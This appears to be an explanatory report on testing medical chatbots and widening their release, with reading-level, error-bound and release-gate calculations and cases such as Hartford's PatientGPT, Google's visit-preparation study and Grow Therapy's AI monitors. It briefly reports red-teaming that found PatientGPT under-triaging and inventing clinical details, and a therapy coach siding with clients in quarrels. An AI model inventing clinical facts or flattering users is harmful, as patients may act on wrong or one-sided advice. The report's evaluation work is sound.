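| Usually wants help with health letters | 8 of 15 (53%) | 40 of 45 (89%) |
| Aged 70 or over | 14 of 20 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| First language not English | 8 of 12 (67%) | 40 of 48 (83%) |

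The overall 80% does not show a serious problem among people who want help with letters. The size of the problem is uncertain, because 8 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. The groups also overlap, so one 75-year-old who struggles with written English may appear in all three rows. The team reads each of the 12 failures to find the cause. If several people took "skip the dose" to mean no more tablets that day, the pharmacist can change the phrase for the next version without waiting for a larger sample.

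An assistant that answers in another language needs its own comprehension checks and a readability formula suited to that language. Hwang and colleagues adapted English formulas to Korean, but they used the scores only to compare chatbots and did not treat them as actual school grade levels.

### When a simpler answer drops a warning

Shortening an answer often improves its score, even if the words removed were the ones that kept the patient safe. Here are three versions of a warning from the invented project:

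| Version | Reading grade |
| --- | --- |
| If you vomit while taking dapagliflozin, go to an emergency department at once, even if your blood sugar is normal. | 12.3 |
| If you vomit while taking dapagliflozin, go to hospital at once. Do this even if your blood sugar is normal. | 6.6 |
| If you throw up on this drug, get help fast. | 0.1 |

The last version has by far the best score, but it leaves out the name of the medicine, where to go, and the warning that a normal blood sugar reading doesn't rule out danger. A patient with a normal reading might phone a friend and go back to bed. The middle version keeps the important facts but misses the sixth-grade target.

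Research on real chatbots gives some evidence that simplicity and completeness conflict. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. The review *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* describes a comparison of answers about knee ligament surgery, where DeepSeek-R1's answers were easier to understand and ChatGPT's were more comprehensive but written at a higher reading level. The two goals don't always conflict, though. In the heart failure study by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek generally scored highest for content quality, and its answers were mostly among the easier ones to read.

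Easier text isn't necessarily safer. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, tested five chatbots on 46 questions about shingles in June 2026. The chatbots differed on all six readability formulas, but not significantly in how often their answers were unsafe. Five dermatologists rated the 230 answers, and a majority judged 66 of them potentially unsafe because of an error or an important omission. Liang and colleagues also cite evidence that asking a chatbot for sixth-grade language can make answers easier to read without necessarily reducing their rated quality. This is a good reason to try such an instruction, but the average quality of many answers could stay the same even if one of them leaves out a vital warning.

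Every rewrite therefore needs a new accuracy check. The earlier grade applies to the old wording, and even a small edit can reverse the meaning by dropping a "not". For wording approved in advance, the pharmacist compares both versions with the list of essential points. If the team gives the assistant a general instruction to write more simply, it treats the result as a new version of the assistant and repeats the offline tests. When the assistant simplifies an answer during a conversation at a volunteer's request, nobody has checked the new text, so the supervisor should compare it with the original before the volunteer leaves.

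### Counting answers that are right and understood

Separate scores for accuracy and comprehension may not show how many volunteers received a correct answer and understood it. A joint score counts an answer only if it passes the accuracy rubric and the volunteer gets both comprehension questions right. In the 60 checks, 57 answers were medically correct and 48 volunteers understood what they read.

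| | Understood | Misunderstood | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| Wrong | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

Of the assistant's 60 checked answers, 95% were accurate and 80% were understood, but only 46 (77%) were both. That rate was 47% (7 of 15) among people who usually want help with health letters, compared with 87% (39 of 45) among the others. Eleven answers were accurate but misunderstood and need clearer wording. The two wrong answers that volunteers understood are especially worrying because those volunteers could have followed the bad advice exactly, so the content of these answers needs to change.

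The joint score can also mislead if the team uses it alone. Suppose the programmers simplify the assistant and repeat the test with 60 new volunteers.

| | Current version | Simplified version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 57 | 50 |
| Understood | 48 | 55 |
| Right and understood | 46 | 46 |
| Wrong but understood | 2 | 9 |

Both versions have a joint score of 77%, but nine volunteers understood a wrong answer from the simplified version, compared with two from the earlier one. Making a wrong answer clearer doesn't change the joint score, but it makes patients more likely to act on the mistake. If the simplified version leaves out warnings about ketoacidosis, the team should reject it despite its better comprehension score.

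## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to widen the release

Suppose the diabetes team finishes its 300 supervised conversations and the reviewing clinicians find no dangerous errors. The patients' forum asks for the link again, and some volunteers want to open the assistant to everyone at the clinic. Before anyone decides, the team should work out how dangerous the assistant could still be, given this result.

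### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the chance that a conversation contains a dangerous error. If conversations are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 conversations, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.9705, so the upper bound is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

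| Clean conversations | Upper bound | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a dangerous-error rate of 1% takes 299 conversations with no dangerous errors, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. If the team finds one dangerous error, it needs 473 conversations to rule out a rate of 1%, and if it finds two, it needs 628.

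In the AMIE study, supervisors stopped none of 100 conversations, which puts the upper bound on the stop rate at almost 3%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that such a system can be safe for patients with most urgent-care complaints. But if one conversation in 40 warranted a stop, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 100. In the Mo trial, GPs found one potentially dangerous inaccuracy in 298 conversations, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. The lower figure doesn't show that Mo is safer than AMIE, because the two trials counted different events. The AMIE study counted conversations that a supervisor interrupted, and the reason could be a patient's distress or wish to leave. In the Mo trial, GPs recorded potentially dangerous inaccuracies whether or not anybody intervened.

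### Why the real bound is higher

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous error. If they catch only 70%, an upper bound of 1% on the rate of dangerous errors they find implies a bound of about 1.4% (1% ÷ 0.7) on the rate of all dangerous errors. The planted errors suggested a catch rate of 70% for the diabetes supervisors, but were compatible with a rate as low as 46%, which would raise the bound to about 2.2%.

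The formula also treats 300 conversations with 60 volunteers as though 300 different people had held them. A volunteer's five conversations tend to involve the same medicines and the same way of writing, so if the first is harmless, the others probably are too. Statisticians divide the number of conversations by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (conversations per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if conversations with the same person are no more alike than conversations with different people, and 1 if all of a person's conversations turn out the same way. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 300 conversations give as much information as about 167 independent ones. The bound rises from 1% to 1.8%, and to about 2.5% after allowing for errors that reviewers miss. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample size would be 60, the number of people, and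 the bound would be 4.9% even if reviewers caught every error. The team can't estimate the correlation from a trial without errors, so it has to choose a cautious value in advance.

Neither correction accounts for similar questions from different people. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, all 34 models got the riskiest question wrong. If 200 of the diabetes conversations are about taking metformin with food, the team learns almost nothing from them about how the assistant answers questions about vomiting on dapagliflozin. The team should therefore publish the number of conversations on each topic beside the overall bound.

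### Looking at the results more than once

Suppose the assistant's true rate of dangerous errors is 1%. It has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test that requires 299 conversations without a dangerous error. If it fails, the team might continue to 473 conversations and accept one error, then to 628 and accept two, then to 773 and accept three. Each test alone would wrongly pass the assistant about 5% of the time, but a team that stops at the first pass will wrongly pass the assistant about 11% of the time.

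Repairs can have the same effect. If the team restarts the count after each repair, but none of the repairs helps, the assistant has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. A report of only the successful attempt would look just like good evidence, so the team should publish every attempt.

Sequential rules fix the number of looks at the data in advance and make each one harder to pass. The simplest version divides the 5% equally. With four looks, each gets 1.25%, and the first requires 437 clean conversations instead of 299. Other versions save most of the 5% for the last look, which makes an early decision to widen rare. These limits apply only to decisions to widen the release. The team can check for harm every day, because the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary pause.

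A Bayesian rule starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the trial, which the team can update after each conversation. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at first, 300 conversations without a dangerous error give a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%. One dangerous error among the 300 reduces that probability to 80%. A probability like this is easier to explain to a charity's trustees than an upper bound.

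However, the team's optimism can influence the prior. If the programmers persuade everyone to count 99 good offline answers as clean conversations, the probability after one dangerous error is 91% instead of 80%. The method also doesn't remove the problem of checking the results repeatedly, since a team that widens the release as soon as the probability reaches 95% will still pass some unsafe assistants by luck. A statistician can simulate thousands of trials of an assistant known to be unsafe, count how often the rule passes it, and tighten the rule until it rarely does.

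### Where the comparison with drug doses breaks down

As in dose-escalation trials, the diabetes team can move in planned steps and go back a step if the current one proves too dangerous, but those trials' group sizes and target rates of harm don't suit an assistant. Cancer trials often look for a dose that causes serious side effects in a fifth to a third of patients, and side effects that common can show up among a few patients at each dose. If an assistant made a dangerous error with 1% of patients, there would be no such error in a group of three 97% of the time.

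The newer dose-escalation designs fit a curve to the results at lower doses to predict toxicity at the next dose. No such curve links one topic to another, so the diabetes team can't predict the assistant's answers about dapagliflozin from its answers about metformin.

Adding people puts more of them at risk, even if the error rate stays the same. At a rate of 1%, the team should expect an average of 0.5 dangerous errors in a group of 50 conversations and 50 in a stage of 5,000. The team should therefore tolerate a lower error rate as the release grows.

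### The gates in the invented project

The team decides whether to widen the release after 10, 100 and 1,000 volunteers. The first decision comes halfway to the safety pause already planned after 20 people. For the second, the team adds 40 volunteers to the original 60, with the same version and supervision, because a corrected bound of 2.5% isn't good enough to go further. The extra 200 conversations take about 83 clinician hours. The third stage needs patients from other clinics. The table's bounds for dangerous errors are corrected for missed errors, and the first two are also corrected for repeat conversations.

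| Measure | After 10 volunteers | After 100 | After 1,000 | If the assistant fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous errors | None in 50 conversations (bound 15%) | None in 500 (bound 1.5%) | At most 1 in 1,000, one drawn at random from each volunteer (bound 0.7%) | Hold. Stop if nobody finds the cause within four weeks |
| Missed emergencies | None in the trial, and none in 30 new written cases | None in the trial, and none in 60 new cases | None in the trial, and none in 150 new cases | Narrow if one topic is to blame, otherwise stop |
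| Comprehension | At least 7 of 10 pass | At least 80% of 100 pass | At least 85% of 200 pass | Hold and rewrite |
| Subgroups | The GP reads every failure | No group below 70% on comprehension | No group below 75%, with at least 50 checks in each | Narrow or hold |
| Incidents | No unresolved incident of grade 3 or 4 | The same | The same | Hold |

The release can be widened only if the assistant passes every row. "Hold" means that no new people join while the team makes repairs and tests them. "Narrow" means removing a topic or a use, and "stop" means ending the trial. The first gate can only catch an assistant that is badly broken, because a bound of 15% is too high to be reassuring.

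Emergencies have their own row because a few hundred ordinary conversations contain very few of them. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms and found that the model repeatedly failed to give urgent advice when there were warning signs. The audit notes that a check of how plausible and fluent the answers were could easily have missed these failures. Even 60 new emergency cases without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of almost 5%.

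Whether a case counts as a missed emergency depends on what the patient reads. Included Health, a US company reporting on its own assistant, says its safety filter failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, but that the assistant still directed those patients to appropriate care. The diabetes team would record such a case as a fault in the filter, not as a missed emergency.

The team could add more rows. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) lists unnecessary over-triage, insufficient information gathering and overreliance by users among the measurable risks of triage tools for patients. But each extra row makes a good assistant more likely to fail by chance. An assistant with a true dangerous-error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 299 conversations, so requiring zero errors will sometimes delay a product that should go ahead.

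### When the average passes and a group fails

Suppose that, after a trial with 100 volunteers, nobody has found a dangerous error or a missed emergency, and every incident is closed. Eighty-two of the volunteers pass on comprehension, above the required minimum of 80%.

| Group | Passed |
| --- | --- |
| Usually wants help with health letters | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Everyone else | 68 of 75 (91%) |
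| All volunteers | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The first group is below the 70% minimum, so the release can't widen. With only 25 people, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 76%, so the result doesn't prove that the assistant falls short. But the assistant must be shown to meet the minimum before the release widens, because a mistaken decision would harm the people who misread its answers.

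The team could widen the release for everyone outside the struggling group, but it couldn't reliably identify through a web page who needs help with letters, and some people would be embarrassed to say so. The GP instead reads the 11 failures and finds that 7 concern missed gliclazide tablets. Only one other person in the group was checked on that topic, and they passed. Without that topic, the group's score would be 13 of 17, or 76%.

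The outcome is to narrow the assistant's scope, so it stops answering questions about missed gliclazide tablets and gives the clinic's number instead. But the GP chose this topic after seeing which answers failed, which inflates the score on the remaining answers. The board therefore requires 25 new checks with people from the same group before the release widens. The pharmacist rewrites the missed-tablet topic, which will need its own tests before it can return.

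Small groups can fail by chance too. If everyone's true pass rate were 80%, a group of 25 would score below 70% about 11% of the time, and at least one of three separate groups would do so about 29% of the time. This is a good reason to respond to a failure by running more checks with that group rather than ending the trial immediately.

### Hartford HealthCare and PatientGPT

In the spring of 2026, Hartford HealthCare, a hospital network in Connecticut, had to decide whether it had enough evidence to widen the release of its chatbot, PatientGPT. The chatbot runs inside the network's patient portal and can read a patient's medical record. K Health, a clinical AI company in which Hartford owns a stake, developed the chatbot (Palmer, 2026, *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*).

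PatientGPT answers general health questions from a large knowledge base. When patients ask about their own symptoms, which happened about a third of the time in early testing, it switches to more abrupt questions based on fixed clinical flowcharts. It then directs them to a doctor, a video consultation, urgent care or an emergency room. If they need urgent or emergency care, it refuses to answer anything else.

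The Hartford Courant's *Your lab results could soon be explained by AI* (March 2026) reported that Hartford planned a phased rollout overseen by licensed clinicians. The beta was open to a limited number of adults in Connecticut, and Hartford told Fierce Healthcare that the chatbot did not diagnose, prescribe or operate autonomously. Cheney's *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (2026) reported that Hartford analysed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety and ran two studies under ethics review before offering the chatbot to all its patients.

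Palmer describes a March pilot of 400 real conversations, all monitored by a clinician. K Health's founder, Shaul, said the pilot revealed no apparent safety issues, adding, "We think we passed the test." It is unclear from the reports whether the 200 interactions were part of the 400. In mid-April, Hartford began offering PatientGPT to tens of thousands of patients. By August it was on track to invite more than a million adults by the end of the year, according to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026).

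The published failure rates come from other tests. Hartford's first red-teaming study, in which testers deliberately tried to make PatientGPT fail, found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. The chatbot under-triaged urgent symptoms, sent patients to the wrong place and invented clinical details. Palmer reports that the study, a preprint, did not specify the scenarios, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess, told Palmer that such a rate isn't abnormal for true red-teaming, and that a very low one would suggest the testers hadn't tried hard enough. Palmer gives no rate for an earlier version, so the 8.5% isn't evidence of improvement.

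*PatientGPT debuts at Hartford and may push health systems to improve care*, an unsigned news summary from The Gentle Light, gives a separate figure of 5.9%, which it attributes to an internal Hartford study. It compares this with roughly 52% for general models in similar scenarios, or nearly 90% fewer high-risk errors. This is weak evidence. The 52% matches the rate in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which came from 64 replies to four cases. If that is its source, the two products answered different questions, so the "90% fewer" means very little.

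None of these reports names who paid for the studies. Both organisations had a financial interest in a good result, though, and none of the reports mentions a pass mark fixed in advance.

If the monitoring clinicians caught every dangerous error, 400 conversations without a safety issue give an upper bound of 0.75% on the rate of such errors, or about 1.1% if the clinicians caught only 70% of them. Across 100,000 conversations, a rate of 0.75% would mean about 750 dangerous errors. The researchers Palmer interviewed also doubted that 400 conversations could cover the variety of a wider release.

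After the pilot, Hartford replaced full monitoring with a system in which clinicians review about 20 random conversations a day. A separate AI agent reviews every conversation. At 20 a day, clinicians would need to find no errors for 15 days to rule out an error rate of 1%, and for 150 days to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Hartford also planned to study each batch of about 1,000 new conversations and report to its AI governance board.

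Hartford released PatientGPT in stages, and its patients can move from the chatbot to a clinician within the same system, which probably makes a wrong answer less harmful. But the step from 400 monitored conversations to tens of thousands of patients was too large for the evidence Hartford had published. Other health systems have taken smaller steps. Sutter Health in California began testing Emmie, a similar chatbot, with fewer than 100 people. When Atlantic Health in New Jersey adopted PatientGPT in August, it started with its own beta phase (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*).

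### What error rate is acceptable

An assistant with a 1% error rate may make one patient much safer and another less safe, depending on what each would have done without it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients have a question about their tablets. At present, 600 phone a nurse line, which gives dangerous advice 0.3% of the time. The other 400 guess, and 3% of them do something dangerous. The assistant's advice is dangerous 1% of the time, and patients follow it.

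| Who uses the assistant | Dangerous outcomes per 1,000 patients |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 13.8 |
| Only the 400 who would have guessed | 5.8 |
| Everybody | 10 |
| Only the 600 who would have phoned | 18 |

The same assistant more than halves the danger in one case and increases it by almost a third in another. The team should therefore ask each volunteer, before the conversation, what they would do without the assistant.

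Comparing the assistant with doing nothing is difficult because the danger of doing nothing depends on the question. It risked severe harm in 37% of the cases that Wu and colleagues used, but doctors had referred those cases to specialists, whereas many questions about tablets can safely wait until morning. Search engines are a harder standard to beat than they may seem. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own judgement, as NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre emphasises.

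General chatbots have no single error rate. In *PatientAgentBench*, AI agents met the standard for clinical safety in 56% to 99% of cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn against generalising from pooled failure rates dominated by one or two kinds of case. The clinician who audited their work also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer to one of the asthma cases, in which the patient gave only symptoms. A project that claims to beat general chatbots should put the same questions to current ones and have clinicians grade all the answers without knowing their source.

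The nurse line is the most relevant comparison for the diabetes clinic's patients because they already have it. A fair test would give nurses and the assistant the same typed messages. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* compared AI tools with the urgency levels that triage nurses had recorded in an emergency department, but the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs, so a disagreement didn't necessarily mean that a tool was wrong. A nurse on the phone can also hear when a patient is out of breath. The team should report that advantage separately, as part of what patients lose when they type instead.

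### Caution and the cost of delay

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the good results reported for medical AI are real but conditional, because the researchers had screened out emergencies and unclear cases beforehand. This is a serious objection to widening quickly, because a wider release brings in people the trial excluded, and the trial's upper bounds don't apply to them.

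jAImes, a patient foundation's chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, was released to the public after six months of informal testing by experts, without a formal validation study. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* reports that experts dismissed most of the concerns flagged in the chatbot's conversations, but that one explicitly suicidal conversation had failed to trigger the emergency procedure. The paper acknowledges that later monitoring cannot undo that exposure, but also argues that the most serious faults could be identified only through real use.

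Turner, of the University of Cincinnati, described this to Palmer as a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can find all the failures without releasing the product, and nobody wants to release it before it is safe. Meanwhile, people are already using AI for health questions. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, and PBS describes a Gallup study in which a small but significant share of respondents used AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. Premkumar, who leads Hartford's medical group, argues that patients are better off with a health system they trust than with "a random chatbot".

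The argument that delay does harm is strongest for people who have nowhere else to ask, but it holds only if the assistant is better than what they do now. In the invented example, giving the 400 guessers an assistant with a 1% error rate would prevent 8 dangerous outcomes. At 2.5%, the corrected bound after the first 300 conversations, it would prevent only 2, and above 3% it would cause more dangerous outcomes than guessing does. The extra 200 supervised conversations take about ten weeks, which seems a reasonable delay for reducing that uncertainty. If the clinic closed its phone line next month, the team could reasonably accept weaker evidence for patients left with nowhere else to ask, provided a clinician still supervised the conversations.

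### Who should decide

Widening the release follows the same procedure as restarting after a pause, in which the board advises, the GP and the charity sign, and the programmers have no vote. The GP judges whether the medical evidence is good enough, and the charity decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Any one of the board, the GP and the charity can impose a hold, but widening needs all three.

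People can be biased toward release even without a financial stake. The foundation behind jAImes had no commercial incentive, yet it released the chatbot without formal validation. People who have given up their evenings to build something for patients may find it even harder to believe that it could hurt those patients. Formal governance doesn't fully remove this bias. Cheney lists the fields represented in Hartford's AI governance, from clinical care and law to cybersecurity, but the list includes neither patients nor outside reviewers.

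The diabetes charity therefore signs the gate table before the first volunteer joins, and nobody may loosen a limit after seeing results from that stage. The board's statistician receives the data directly and calculates the bounds before the programmers see them. If data are missing, the decision is to hold. One board member, chosen by lot, must write the strongest case against widening the release, and the charity publishes it with the decision.

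The charity also keeps its funding deadlines separate from the gates. If a grant pays out only when 1,000 people have used the assistant, everyone deciding whether to widen the release has a reason to read the evidence generously. The charity should ask the funder to pay for a completed review instead, even if the review leads to a decision to stop.

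## Widening the release in steps and watching for new problems

Suppose the hypothetical diabetes assistant has passed its gate at 100 volunteers, and the board, the GP and the charity have agreed to widen the release. They still have to decide which aspects to widen.

| What can widen | Now | Possible next step | New problem it could bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 100 volunteers | 1,000 people from several clinics | More dangerous errors in total, even at the same rate |
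| Kinds of patient | Nobody with serious kidney disease | People with kidney disease | The usual metformin advice may be wrong for them |
| Topics | Three kinds of tablet | Insulin | Advice that depends on the latest blood sugar reading |
| Languages | English | Polish | Danger phrases that the software doesn't recognise |
| Hours | Supervised shifts | Nights and weekends | Nobody answers the clinic's phone |
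| Supervision | A live observer | Reading the next day | Wrong answers reach patients uncorrected |

When two changes are made together, one can hide the effect of the other. Suppose the team lets the assistant answer questions about insulin in the same week that next-day readers replace the live observers. The insulin questions double the true rate of dangerous errors from 0.5% to 1%, but the observers noticed 80% of such errors and the readers notice only 40%. The recorded rate therefore stays at 0.4%, and the team wrongly concludes that the assistant handles insulin questions safely.

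The team has to loosen supervision before adding volunteers, because supervising 1,000 volunteers live for five conversations each would take about 2,080 clinician hours. It first tries reading conversations the next day with the current 100 volunteers, keeping the topics, hours and version the same. For the first month, an observer also watches live so the team can count the errors that the next-day readers miss. The team adds volunteers only after this check.

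Making one change per stage is slow, since six changes at three months each take a year and a half. Even then, the team has tested each change only in the conditions of its own stage. If the assistant works in Polish during the day and in English at night, the team still doesn't know whether it works in Polish at night.

### Hospital rollouts in 2026

Emmie, an assistant from the medical-records company Epic, answers patients' questions from their own records. After Sutter Health's test with fewer than 100 people, Reid Health, which serves parts of Indiana and Ohio, switched Emmie on for a small group of employees in April, as Palmer reported. "I don't really have any data," Reid's chief digital officer, Siddiqui, said at the time. About five weeks later, on 12 May, Reid Health (2026) announced that patients could use Emmie, in English only, by turning on the Preview Features setting. Reid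 said the employee programme had given it and Epic a chance to refine the assistant, but neither Reid's announcement nor Epic's own post about Reid gives error rates. In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, an Epic director says that access to the patient's chart makes a large difference to accuracy and safety, but gives no figures. Another health system, Community Health Network, adopted Emmie in August, according to Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026).

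Starting with employees, as Alan also did with Mo, is an easy way to find software faults. But hospital employees tend to know medical words and who to call, so they don't represent patients well. The opt-in setting has a similar drawback, since people who search a menu for unfinished features are probably confident with software.

Vanderbilt Health, in Tennessee, chose a narrower task. Its assistant asks the patient a few follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message to the care team, which the patient can edit or ignore. It gives no medical advice. Vanderbilt Health began on 1 April at one primary care clinic, planned to add others over the following months, and intends eventually to make the assistant the default. The project grew out of a 2024 study by Vanderbilt researchers, in which AI-written follow-up questions were as clear and concise as clinicians' questions and more useful.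 This is reasonable support for a tool that only asks questions, although it doesn't show how patients respond to them. Once the assistant is the default, it will also reach patients who would never have chosen it.

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 3 December that Duke is extending a voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot on its nurse triage line. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses from 75% to 26%, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year. These figures measure workload. Yesil points out that a slight fever in someone on chemotherapy can signal a life-threatening infection. An agent that mistook such a call for a routine one would also reduce the nurses' workload, so it would be more useful to know how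 many urgent calls the agent held back, and for how long.

None of these accounts gives a rate of dangerous errors among patients. That matters least at Vanderbilt, where a clinician still writes the reply.

### Using a lottery to get a fair comparison

A project that can't serve everyone at once can use the wait to measure the assistant's effect. Suppose 1,600 people at several clinics want the diabetes assistant, and the project has room for 800. The first 800 to reply would probably be keener and better with computers than the rest. If the project draws 800 names at random instead, the two groups should differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The other 800 get access three months later. Until then they phone the nurse line, search the web or guess, which shows what would have happened without the assistant. Comparing the same people before and after they get access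 is weaker evidence, because a new leaflet or a stomach bug going round could also change their behaviour.

The team has to compare everyone selected in the lottery with everyone who wasn't, including people who never opened the assistant. MATRI's developers did this when they counted messages per assigned user. Comparing only the people who used the assistant would again overrepresent the keen volunteers, whom the lottery was supposed to spread evenly between the groups.

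The groups also have to be large. Suppose that over three months, 3% of people without the assistant do something dangerous with their pills, compared with 1% of people who use it. With 800 people in each group, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each, the chance is below 20%. If only half of the people given access use the assistant, the difference between the groups shrinks to one percentage point, and the team needs about five times as many people.

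### Google's visit-preparation study

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 5,960 US adults joined through Google's health app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots in a 1:2:2 ratio. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same screens, and only their hidden instructions differed.

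The control chatbot answered health questions, avoided medical advice and kept a summary for the visit. The other two chatbots, one standard and one more concise, also followed a fixed sequence of asking about the patient's situation, explaining what was likely to happen at the appointment, giving general information, and suggesting questions for the clinician. Tan and colleagues pooled these two chatbots' results because they were similar.

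Most of the people who joined never reached the analysis.

| | Control | Preparation chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who started | 321 | 1,335 |
| Their conversations | 378 | 1,579 |
| Conversations in the analysis | 141 | 725 |
| Conversations that clinicians rated | 83 | 189 |
| Conversations with a survey straight afterwards | 79 | 381 |
| Follow-up replies from people who had since seen a clinician | 13 | 46 |

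The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 people. It excluded conversations that were empty or not about health, that began outside the intended part of the app, or that involved ineligible people. Three primary care clinicians who did not know the study's design rated a random sample of completed conversations on five-point scales. The table shows the share of conversations that scored 4 or 5. On the clinicians' measures, a conversation counted only if every relevant step scored 4 or 5.

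| | Control | Preparation chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians: comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Clinicians: medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Clinicians: appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Patients: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients: satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |

The differences were statistically significant on every measure except safety and appropriateness. Tan and colleagues conclude that the structured chatbots were more useful without being less safe. The evidence that they were more useful is fairly good, but the evidence on safety is weaker. Of the 189 conversations with the preparation chatbots, 12 fell short on safety, compared with 3 of 83 in the control group. Those results are compatible with anything from the preparation chatbots being about 3 percentage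 points safer to their being 8 points less safe. A rating of 3 or lower doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was in danger.

Random assignment protected the comparison less than a reader might assume from the figure of 5,960, because exclusions removed 63% of the control group's conversations and 54% of those with the preparation chatbots. The remaining groups were preparing for somewhat different visits, with specialist appointments accounting for 35.2% of conversations with the preparation chatbots and 22.7% of those in the control group. The advantages in feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction remained after Tan and colleagues adjusted for visit type.

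About 42% of the analysed conversations stopped before the end, and the clinicians rated only completed ones. If people left because the chatbot annoyed them or missed the point, the ratings are too high. The researchers also sent a survey 14 days later. They got few replies from people who had seen a clinician, and those replies showed no significant difference between groups in how the visit went. Every group had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than a handwritten list.

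Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A team that monitors only patient satisfaction after widening a release could therefore miss a drop in medical quality.

A larger test may follow. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (February 2026), Schaekermann and Chen announced that Google and Included Health would compare conversational AI with standard practice among consenting patients across the United States. The study was then awaiting ethics approval, and the announcement gave no sample size or date for results.

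### When nobody can read everything

Suppose the diabetes assistant later passes the gate at 1,000 people and settles at 2,000 conversations a month, too many for clinicians to read. Turner asked Palmer how a hospital would learn that a patient had received advice that wasn't urgent enough if no human or automated reviewer had flagged the conversation.

The hospital can't count on patients to report problems, since even clinicians may give little feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Brussels hospital's assistant that searches and summarises patients' records for staff. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings,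 on fewer than 1% of the answers. The ratings were split almost evenly between positive and negative, as they had been in the pilot. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers gave more ratings because they were unusually enthusiastic and knew that the project team was watching them. If people become one-sixth as likely to report a bad answer, complaints fall by five-sixths even though the assistant is no better.

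A patient's doctor may not see the problem either. TechTarget reported that when Epic launched Emmie's chat, care teams had no access to the transcripts because Epic was worried about patients' privacy. Patients may well ask more honest questions if their doctors aren't reading, but the health system then needs another way to find bad answers.

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, combines several methods to oversee the AI coach its clients use between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe ten months and about 350,000 conversations with the coach. They argue against having clinicians read every conversation, citing research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

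The company first limits the coach's role and tests the coach through simulated conversations, adversarial testing and a pilot. Once clients are using the coach, a separate language model checks each message for danger while the coach prepares its reply. In serious cases, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again. Another model later scores every conversation. Clinicians review safety events first. They then read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations than of the rest, which they sample at random.

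This reading led to at least two fixes. The safety model had been unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. The coach had also been siding with clients in quarrels, partly because its memory of earlier conversations filled up with the client's version of events. The company shortened the memory, and scores later improved.

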